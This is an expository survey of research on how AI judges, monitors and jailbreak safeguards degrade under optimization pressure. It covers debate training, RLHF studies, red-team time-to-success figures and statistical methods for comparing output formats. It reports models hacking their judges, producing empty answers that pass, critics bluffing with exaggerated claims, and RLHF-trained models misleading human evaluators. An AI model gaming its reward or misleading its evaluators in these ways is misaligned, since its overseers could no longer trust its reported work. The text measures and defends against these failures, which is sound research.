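Two formats that seemed likely to help the judge worsened the results. In one, the solver had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary bare solutions, and judge hacking eventually became more severe. Kenton and colleagues speculate that following the format used up effort the model needed for the mathematics. The judge may well find numbered steps easier to check when nobody is optimizing against it, but this experiment did not measure that separately.

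In the other format, the judge chose between two solutions. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would keep the judge from accepting a convincing wrong one. Instead, the model learned to exploit this judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary and had no held-out questions for validation.

Debate worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. Runs with different limits had similar peaks, but the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated. The limits also make it harder for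 the critic to explain a subtle mistake, so developers may need another solution to use debate on long or complicated answers.

Even with the limits, the critics often relied on capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. The researchers then trained critics using the correct answers to see whether the model could do better. A critic rewarded for judging the solution correctly itself learned to do so reasonably well, but progress was slow when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could therefore learn to recognize errors but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind.

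### A judge that rejects correct answers

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, debate improved the solver but made the judge much less accurate. The solver was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model trained on competition mathematics, and the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, debate led to higher solver accuracy than training on the judge's approval of solutions without debate, but lower accuracy than training on the correct answers. With four-turn debates, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps.

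The judge had begun to reject correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. A plot of the catch rate alone would not have shown this problem. A judge that sees only the solutions may approve too many of them. Adding a critic can make it reject too many instead, so any test of debate should also report the false-alarm rate.

The solver kept improving despite the unreliable judge because the training method compared each solution's reward with the average for the same question. A low approval rate therefore did not matter as long as the judge approved correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, only 54% of its verdicts are right, but it is still five times as likely to approve a correct solution as a wrong one.

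Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the difficulty of the questions. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to point out, so bluffing may be its best option. In the debate-training study, both the solver and the critic still had plenty of room to improve.

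The word limits probably matter too, because critics in the debate-training study dominated the judge without them. The two experiments' results are therefore more similar than the headlines suggest, since in both an unconstrained critic tends to hack the judge. The results differ for the solver, whose accuracy collapsed in one experiment and kept rising in the other. Speaking order can't explain this difference by itself, because the critic spoke last both in the Qwen experiment and in the format that worked for Kenton and colleagues. The Qwen results come from a single random seed, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

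### Accurate on fixed tests, hacked in training

Even a judge that is given the correct answer can be hacked. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that only decide whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. Developers often use a program with hand-written rules for this. More than 99% of the answers such programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers because the answers were in an unexpected form, such as 90° instead of 0.5π. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models.

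The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the program rejected. They tried both the original model and a version they had tuned to judge better. The table shows how each judge did on a fixed set of answers and how accurate a solver became when trained with it. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted.

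| Second judge | Precision | Recall | Solver's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
| Small model, untuned | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| The same model, tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |

The tuned judge was better on both fixed measures, but training against it produced a worse solver. After about 450 training iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply and diverged from the verdicts of GPT-4o, the reference judge. The solver had found answers with no mathematical content that the tuned judge accepted, and the solver's accuracy eventually collapsed.

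Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges on 13 kinds of empty or misleading answer. On one kind, tuning had raised the small judge's acceptance rate from 21.7% to 35.0%. The untuned judge was also easy to fool, even though the solver never hacked it in training. The researchers suspect that their solver wasn't capable enough to find the flaw, so the untuned judge's good result in training may not hold against a stronger solver. It is best to use both tests, since each can miss a problem that the other finds.

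The most robust judge in these tests gave a verdict without first writing any reasoning. It accepted about 1% or less of the misleading answers in the main categories, and when the researchers trained a solver against it, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues recommend such judges because, they argue, written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict.

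Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Giving the gold judge's written grading criteria to judges that answered without reasoning did not fix them, while longer reasoning by the judges led to higher gold scores. Those scores are unreliable because the trained models had learned to mislead the gold judge, even though the researchers had instructed it to guard against manipulation. The tuned judges with and without reasoning had performed fairly similarly on a fixed test.

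The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Comparing an answer with a reference takes little thought, so reasoning helps little and adds some risk. Assessing writing without a reference is harder, and a judge that answers immediately may have to rely on superficial features. In both studies, though, results on a fixed test did little to predict how differently the judges would fare when models were trained against them.

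### Which mistakes do harm

A judge can make many mistakes and still train a model well. To find out which mistakes matter, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues built a task whose true reward can be computed exactly (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026). In this task, a list of rules decides whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible combinations of these features, few enough for a program to work out which features settled each decision. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions by citing those features.

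The true reward is based on the F1 score, which combines precision, here the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of necessary features that the explanation cited:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against judges with different flaws and also calculated the true reward. One judge checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. Late in training, the model cited eight features for a decision that depended on three. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, for an F1 score of about 0.55, but this judge would give it full marks. Over the run, the judge's reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

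The results for the other judges varied widely. The true reward started at 0.73 in every case, and two figures mean two runs.

| Judge | True reward after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only that no necessary feature is missing | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision to allow or block | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
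| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Uses a list with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| A language model that reads the explanation | 0.87 |

The judge that checked only the decision was useless rather than hacked. Every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so training had nothing to reinforce in 137 of the 150 steps. The judge's approval stayed at 100% throughout, which could easily be mistaken for success.

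The judge with a missing rule did no measurable harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. This kind of training compares several answers to the same question, so marking all of them too low by the same amount changes nothing. In a test before training, leaving out the most important rule changed about 10% of the allow-or-block decisions, but the judge preferred the worse of two explanations only about 4% of the time, a rate Arunkumar and colleagues call the selection error. The selection error was 21% for the judge that ignored irrelevant features and 50%, no better than chance, for the one that checked only the decision.

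They also found that judges that overrate answers did more damage than judges that underrate them. Let damage be the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward, *s* the selection error, and *u* the share of training steps that had any effect. In the original runs, the results roughly followed

damage ≈ β × *s* × *u*

with β about 1.81 for judges that overrated answers on average and 0.77 for judges that underrated them. With *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.5, the predicted damage is about 0.18 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. A judge that overrates answers tends to reward some specific bad habit, which the model can learn. One that underrates them mostly fails to reward good answers.

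The researchers fitted this formula after the original runs, and its constants did not hold in new runs. In ten further runs with different software and models, the judge that ignored irrelevant features always caused some damage, but only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The language-model judge's good result also comes from a single run, on a task where reading an explanation mostly means noting which features it cites.

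One change did affect the damage as predicted. Giving a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, more preparation before training raised its initial score from 0.672 to 0.764 and increased the damage from the same flawed judge from 0.017, which was within the margin of error, to 0.087. The less prepared version had apparently not been capable enough to exploit the flaw, as with the untuned judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

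## Curves with human judges and human attackers

Most curves so far use models as both judge and attacker, because a model can judge thousands of answers cheaply. Experiments with people produce far fewer data points and usually measure effort in minutes or hours.

### People judging before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours of human work to compare how well people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In the first of two tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes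 to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

The first group could see the passage, but reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so they could only search it for evidence. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct verdicts. Before the study, the researchers ran a trial and dropped people who were careless, cheated or agreed with everything.

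| Task and source of reward | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was correct. The evaluators' catch rates fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30% and from 70% to 52%. Greater leniency can't fully explain these drops, because more lenient evaluators would also have accepted more correct answers, offsetting much of the rise in errors. Each catch rate comes from only about 100 questions that both versions of the model got wrong, but the drops are much larger than the sampling error of about seven points.

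Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible people or a loss of effort had caused the result. The average evaluator's error rate rose significantly in all three set-ups, though the rise was barely significant in programming (*p* = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

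This pressure curve has two points. It doesn't show whether the catch rate fell early in training, fell steadily, or was still falling at the end, so a developer could not use it to decide when to stop. A third point would not have taken much work, since judging 250 answers from a half-trained model would take at most 12.5 hours for reading and 42 hours for programming.

The study also provides some evidence on whether curves made with machine judges apply to people, because the training used only automatic rewards. For programming, the researchers watched people check code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59 against 0.63). In the cases the researchers describe, the trained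 model's faulty programs passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first one. When the researchers rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. The effects of optimizing against a machine can therefore extend to people when the machine checks answers as people do.

### A dispute about the training runs

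Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the reading model was given only about the first 480 tokens of each story during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly more often, but it could still learn to make its answers more convincing.

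Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check long documents. The first argument is a weak defence of the general claim, since a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would probably fix the problem. The second is more reasonable, but unlike the reward model,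 the study's human evaluators could at least search the story.

The human results are valid for the answers people saw. The repeat experiment doesn't settle whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers, because it involved no human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody measured whether those had become harder to catch. The criticism applies less to the programming result. Training cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

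### Minutes per successful attack

Researchers can measure how long human attackers take to get a wrong answer past the judge. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, did this with a judge that had to reject story continuations in which a character was injured. Contractors tried to write injurious continuations that the judge would accept. The researchers trained the judge on the successful attempts, a method called adversarial training, and measured how long new attacks took. Some contractors had a software tool to help them edit their text.

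| Average time per success (95% confidence interval) | Original judge | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

A test on ordinary text would not have shown this improvement. Of 100,033 unoptimized continuations, 2,447 were injurious, and the judge missed two of these before adversarial training and two after. Its catch rate was 99.9% each time, with a false-alarm rate of about 25%.

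Ziegler and colleagues calculated the averages by dividing the total time spent by the number of successes. If attackers succeed at a constant rate, with an average of *m* minutes per success, then

chance that the judge holds out for *t* minutes = *e*^(−*t*/*m*)

This is the earlier formula for repeated drafts, with time in place of N. Adversarial training raised the judge's chance of lasting an hour from 5% to 26% against contractors without the tool, and from 1% to 10% against contractors with it. The tool cancelled most of the benefit of training, since a contractor with it could beat the trained judge in 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for a contractor without it to beat the original judge.

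The comparison is fairly reliable because the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a version of the judge each day without revealing which. Other contractors confirmed that each successful continuation was injurious. The successes against the trained judge seemed somewhat milder, with injuries more often implied than described. If the researchers had counted only serious failures, training might have more than doubled the time.

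### Expert hours in official reports

Since 2025, government testers and AI companies have reported similar figures for safeguards, which include judges that decide whether a model's response is too harmful to show. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguard on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found one for every system it had tested. It compared the safeguards by how long its experts took to find one.

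For two systems released six months apart, the times to success were 10 minutes and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Each figure seems to come from a single successful effort. If so, and if times to success follow the formula above, the true ratio between the averages could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second safeguard was probably stronger, but the data give little indication of how much. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a publicly known weakness, so they exclude the time someone else spent discovering it.

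The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that AISI took six hours to get past another system's safeguard. OpenAI then updated the safeguard, so the figure applies only to the earlier version.

In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gave results from several groups that had tested its cybersecurity safeguards, some of them on a related model with similar protection:

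| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours | Success on single requests |
| AISI | About two more days | Partial success on tasks with several steps |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on one task |
| Public competition | Around 1,000 hours | Two successes on single tasks, no universal jailbreak |

The same AISI team, testing the same safeguard, needed a few hours by one definition of failure and days by another, and had not yet reliably completed long tasks when Anthropic published the results. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic has proposed a severity scale because no common standard exists. AISI warned that its times for Fable 5 were not comparable with those from its other tests, because it had spent much of the effort adapting its methods to longer tasks.

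Anthropic estimated the figure for the public competition by converting about 100,000 attempts to hours, which works out to 36 seconds per attempt. If all participants had the same constant chance of success per hour, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would imply an average of at least 330 hours per success, with 95% confidence. AISI's faster progress, though on easier goals, suggests that this average would be a poor guide to what a skilled team can do.

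### Ten testers, four without a success

Many of these efforts ended without success. Statisticians call such observations censored, because the tester would have needed more time than was recorded, by an unknown amount. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they deal with it by estimating a survival curve.

Suppose ten testers attack a judge separately, for up to 20 hours each. Six succeed, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 18 hours. Four never do: one leaves after 6 hours, another after 10, and two use the full 20. The simplest summaries all mislead:

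- The average time of the six successful testers is 8 hours. This ignores the people who found the judge hardest to beat.
- Counting the four unsuccessful testers as if they had succeeded when they stopped gives 10.4 hours, which is also too low.
- Four of the ten testers never beat the judge, but it would be wrong to conclude that the judge withstands 40% of testers for 20 hours, because two of the four stopped much earlier.

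The Kaplan–Meier method uses each tester's data for as long as that tester worked. Each time a tester succeeds, it multiplies the running estimate by the share of active testers who did not succeed at that moment.

| Hours | Testers still working | Calculation | Estimated share the judge withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 90% × 8/9 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 80% × 7/8 | 70% |
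| 8 | 6 | 70% × 5/6 | 58% |
| 12 | 4 | 58% × 3/4 | 44% |
| 18 | 3 | 44% × 2/3 | 29% |

The number of active testers drops from eight to six between hours 5 and 8 because one succeeded and another left. The last column is a pressure curve with hours on the horizontal axis. It first falls below 50% at 12 hours, which is the estimated median time to beat the judge. Dividing total time by successes, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives 104/6, or an average of 17.3 hours per success. Unlike Kaplan–Meier, this calculation handles censoring correctly only if the chance of success per hour stays constant.

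Both methods assume that people who stop early are no better or worse at beating the judge than those who continue. If testers leave because they are stuck, the judge will look weaker than it is. In the example, 40% of testers would have failed to beat the judge within 20 hours if neither early leaver could have succeeded by then, and 20% if both would have. Fixed session lengths reduce this problem.

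Ten testers are also too few for precise results. The 95% confidence interval for the final 29% runs from about 5% to 61%. Researchers need about 65 successes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that one judge takes twice as long to beat as another, assuming equal numbers of testers and a constant ratio between the success rates. Ziegler and colleagues could collect that many because each success took less than an hour. Their final set of tool-assisted attacks contained about 1,300 injurious continuations. A team that takes seven hours per success would need more than 450 hours.

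### Why hours are hard to compare

Results depend heavily on the attacker's skill. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its experts took to develop a similar attack. In the story experiment, the contractors' successes against the trained judge were often borderline, while the researchers found clearer failures, partly because they searched differently. Averaging over testers of mixed skill can also flatten the curve, because the best testers succeed early and drop out of the calculation, leaving a larger share of weaker testers. A reader could mistake this flattening for a sign that the judge has only a few flaws.

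Testers also learn as they work. Ziegler and colleagues kept each contractor on one version of the judge for a whole day, which gave the contractors time to discover its weaknesses. Learning can also carry over between tests. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's external testers, took five days to adapt an approach it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards, so five days would be a poor estimate of the time a new team would need.

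If testers share discoveries, their results are no longer independent. Suppose the testers who succeeded after 3 and 5 hours in the example had copied the one who succeeded after 2. The data would then contain four independent discoveries instead of six, and the confidence interval should be wider. If all ten testers instead work as a team, starting together and sharing everything, the judge fails after 2 hours on the clock but 20 person-hours of work.

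A bounty that pays only for success gives people a reason to quit once a judge seems too hard to fool, and this kind of censoring makes the judge look weaker. Anthropic's private competition received 2,000 submissions, none successful, and the company continued it as hourly paid work, partly to keep participants engaged. Hourly pay makes it easier to keep people working for a fixed time but gives them less reason to hurry.

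AI tools may be the hardest problem. The editing tool in the 2022 experiment made contractors about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Participants in Anthropic's competitions had no programmatic access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. Forkast reports that OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. If ten people had supervised that search full-time for a month, it would have used more than 400 GPU-hours for each hour they worked.

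Results measured in money can be censored too. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. For two of the models, it found none below an estimated $14,000. The cost of breaking the strongest safeguards is therefore unknown, and the reported gap of more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest is a minimum.

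## Whether the shape of the curve changes which output format looks best

Suppose a developer wants to choose whichever of two output formats makes it harder to get wrong answers past the judge. In format A, every wrong draft passes with probability 0.02, whatever the question. In format B, wrong drafts never pass on 90% of questions, but each passes with probability 0.5 on the other 10%. After N independent drafts, the catch rate is 0.98^N in format A and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5^N in format B.

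| | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 6 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 98% | 90.4% | 88.6% | 82% | 13% |
| Format B | 95% | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90% | 90% |

Format A looks better in a test with one draft per question, but the curves cross between five and six drafts, and format B is 77 percentage points ahead after 100 drafts. A developer who looked only at the one-draft result would pick the wrong format for anyone willing to write six drafts.

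This assumes that the attacker has to succeed on one particular question. An attacker who needs only one success, on any question, can submit one draft on each of many questions. Each draft has a 2% chance of passing in format A and a 5% chance in format B, so the first success takes an average of 50 drafts in A and 20 in B. Format A is safer against this attacker, and the pass rates at N = 1 rank the two formats correctly.

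### Features of a curve and the decisions they serve

The table lists the features on which two curves can differ, with their values for the two formats.

| Feature | Format A | Format B | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level, at N = 1 | 98% | 95% | Choosing a format for answers nobody has optimized |
| Slope, as the loss from 10 to 20 drafts | 15 points | Almost none | Estimating the cost of slightly more pressure |
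| Point of sharpest decline | About 50 drafts | 1 to 2 drafts | Deciding when people should start inspecting answers |
| Floor | 0% | 90% | Facing an attacker with practically unlimited drafts |
| Effort at which the catch rate falls below 50% | 35 drafts | Never | Limiting how many attempts a user gets |
| Area under the curve, as the average from 1 to 10 drafts | 90% | 91% | Choosing when the effort could be anywhere in that range |
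| Crossing point | Between 5 and 6 drafts | Between 5 and 6 drafts | Choosing between the formats when the likely effort is known |

Some of these features depend on the scale of the graph's horizontal axis. The table gives the point of sharpest decline on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of N takes up the same width. On a linear axis, judge accuracy for format A falls most per extra draft at the beginning.

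The choice of axis can reverse a ranking by area. From 1 to 10 drafts, format B has the higher average on a linear axis (91.0% against 89.6%), but format A has the higher average on a logarithmic axis (92.5% against 91.6%), which gives more weight to small numbers of drafts. Anyone who reports an area is therefore making an assumption about which levels of effort are likely, and should state it.

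The choice of threshold can also change which format looks best. Suppose judge accuracy falls below 93% after four drafts with format A and after two with format B, so A looks harder to break. If accuracy with B never falls below 50%, B looks unbreakable at that threshold. Researchers should fix the threshold before the test, based on how many wrong answers the judge's user can tolerate, so that they can't pick one that suits their favourite format.

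### Crossings in published tests

The clearest examples of crossing curves come from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed reporting robustness as a whole curve instead of a figure at a single attack size. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) plotted such curves for other researchers' published classifiers. The table shows the share of colour photographs that four of these classifiers still classified correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 1, 4 or 8 steps out of 255.

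| Training method | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several distance measures | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The best classifier in the first column is the worst in the last, though by only one point. Of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one attack size.

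Adding a few more sizes doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of attack sizes with no size in common, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier wins at every size in the first set and the other wins at every size in the second. They also found curves that changed slope near the attack size the classifier had been trained to resist, which may be a sign of overfitting to that size. A judge tuned against best-of-16 could likewise stay accurate up to N = 16 and then lose accuracy quickly.

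For language model judges, few studies vary both the output format and the optimization pressure. None seems to have compared proofs, citations, code and step-by-step explanations under rising pressure in one experiment. The most direct evidence on stepwise explanations comes from the debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues. Numbered steps did worse than ordinary solutions both early and late in training, so crossing curves did not affect which of those two formats looked better. The curves for solutions with and without a critique probably did cross, since the model trained without a critic learned faster at first, partly because of its higher learning rate, and fell behind later.

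Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared two ways of judging the same programs under best-of-N selection. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems. Zhou measured over-approval, defined as how often the judge approved the selected program minus how often that program passed hidden tests. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, over-approval at N = 16 was 38 percentage points, and 23 points when the judge had to commit to its own solution before assessing the program.

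At N = 1, the judge that committed to a solution first had no over-approval, so a test with one draft would have made the problem look solved. The judge could still have made mistakes, because wrongly approved and wrongly rejected programs cancel out in this measure. Committing first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse at N = 16, raising its over-approval from 59 to 64 points. Most of the solutions this judge committed to were wrong.

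Zhou also trained a model on grade-school mathematics. When the judge assessed the solution it was shown, its catch rate fell from 35% to 11% after training. In separate runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the solution and compared only the final answers. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This is effectively the bare-answer format, and it was robust because the model's explanation could not influence the judge. However, the judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so it hardly needed the explanation. On harder problems, a judge given only a bare answer may have no way to check it.

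Most other comparisons of formats use errors that nobody optimized. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite proofs as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check the modules one by one. On 16 research-level proofs, this method found 66% of the errors that mathematicians had identified, compared with 54% when the model read the original proofs. In both cases, about three quarters of the flagged errors were real. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that interactive explanations helped people verify answers more accurately than ordinary written reasoning did.

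Neither result shows what would happen if a model learned to write wrong answers for the new format. The rewriting step in the first study might help an attacker, because if the rewriter accidentally repairs a mistake, the checker has nothing to find.

### Formats that attackers write badly

A format can seem robust because the attacker hasn't learned to write it. Suppose a well-written wrong proof passes 5% of the time, but the attacking model follows the required structure in only one draft out of five and the judge rejects the rest, so only 1% of all drafts pass. The catch rate after ten drafts is 90%, compared with 60% against a model that always follows the structure. The format's apparent advantage may disappear after the attacker has had a little training.

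One way to detect this is to have the same model write correct answers in the format. If the judge rejects most of those too, it is probably reacting to bad writing. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may be good at explaining correct answers and bad at disguising wrong ones.

A fair comparison therefore needs a separate attack tuned to each format, with the same amount of tuning for both. Zhou's comparison on programs doesn't meet this standard, because the model wrote the programs once and no attacker adapted them to a judge that commits to its own solution first. Kim and Lee removed a different handicap in their experiment with separate solving and rewriting. They gave the "sneaky" rewriter the correct answer so that it could argue for a different one without first solving the problem.

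The same applies to critics. In preliminary runs for the debate-training study, critics that stayed frozen while the solver learned gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. The format was still a solution with a critique, but the critic, which was supposed to help the judge, could not adapt.

### Equal budgets and equal strictness

A draft with detailed steps takes more computation to write and judge than a bare answer, so two formats given the same number of drafts can use different amounts of computation. Barkallah and colleagues ran both of their methods the same number of times, but each run of the modular method needs a separate call for every module. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole difference on the research-level proofs, because repeating the ordinary check barely increased the number of errors it found.

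How long the judge can think also matters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations helped judges decide if answers to competition-style mathematics problems were correct.

| Judge | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, no reasoning | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Language models, with reasoning | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| People | 83.6% | 80.9% |

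Explanations raised language models' accuracy by 30 points when the models had to answer immediately, but by only six when they could reason first. A researcher could produce almost any ranking of the formats by letting the judge reason first in one but not the other. The difference for people is too small to be reliable with only 19 students, who each judged eight answers of each kind.

A comparison of output formats also has to keep the prompt equally strict. Zhou found that one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, caught every wrong program with a strict prompt but also rejected 90% of the correct ones. With a more lenient prompt, it caught 8% of the wrong programs and rejected 3% of the correct ones. If a new format were tested with the strict prompt and the old format with the lenient one, the new format would seem to have caused this difference.

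To compare formats fairly, researchers can set each format's approval threshold so that the judge rejects the same share of correct answers (the false-alarm rate), such as 5%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) chose a separate threshold for each judge in each environment because the judges used different parts of a 0 to 10 scale. It makes sense to match the formats at N = 1 and then keep the thresholds fixed, since a developer without known answers couldn't keep adjusting them. The report should still give the false-alarm rate at every level of optimization pressure.

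### The same questions and correct labels

Researchers should test both formats on the same questions, and the confidence intervals should reflect the number of questions. Suppose a researcher tests format B on 100 questions with 100 wrong drafts each. Treating the 10,000 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points for the catch rate at N = 1. The true standard error is about 1.5 points, because the result depends mostly on how many of the 100 questions happen to be weak. At N = 100, the true standard error is 3 points, and writing more drafts on the same questions would hardly reduce it.

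The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, and the answers within each one, and recalculate both curves each time. Zhou resampled problems and kept each problem's results for the two ways of judging together, which removes differences in difficulty that affect both formats equally. Committing first reduced over-approval by 15 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 24.

Wrong labels are especially harmful to curves. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong, and its researchers abandoned several datasets for this reason. Suppose 1% of the drafts labelled as wrong are actually correct, and a perfect judge accepts them. After N drafts, the measured catch rate would be 0.99^N, which is 90% at N = 10 and 37% at N = 100. The judge would appear to fail under pressure despite making no mistakes. If labels are less reliable in one format than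 in the other, the curves could cross for this reason alone. People should therefore check the drafts that pass at high N before counting them as successful attacks.

### When a critique helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critique helps and tried to rule out several other explanations for the gain. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution. In the debate format, the same model also played a critic, who could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

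The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct solutions and for recognizing wrong ones. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't favour a judge that approves nearly everything, as judges tend to do when they hear only from the solver. The last column gives the gain over consultancy, in percentage points.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
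| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while the false-alarm rate stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence that debate didn't simply make them stricter.

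The researchers also checked whether debate won only because it used more computation. On programming, they gave consultancy a second consultant. This made no significant difference for the first pairing in the table and made the judge worse for the third. They didn't run this check on the puzzles. The judge's instructions mattered more, since the simpler prompt described earlier roughly halved debate's lead in the first pairing.

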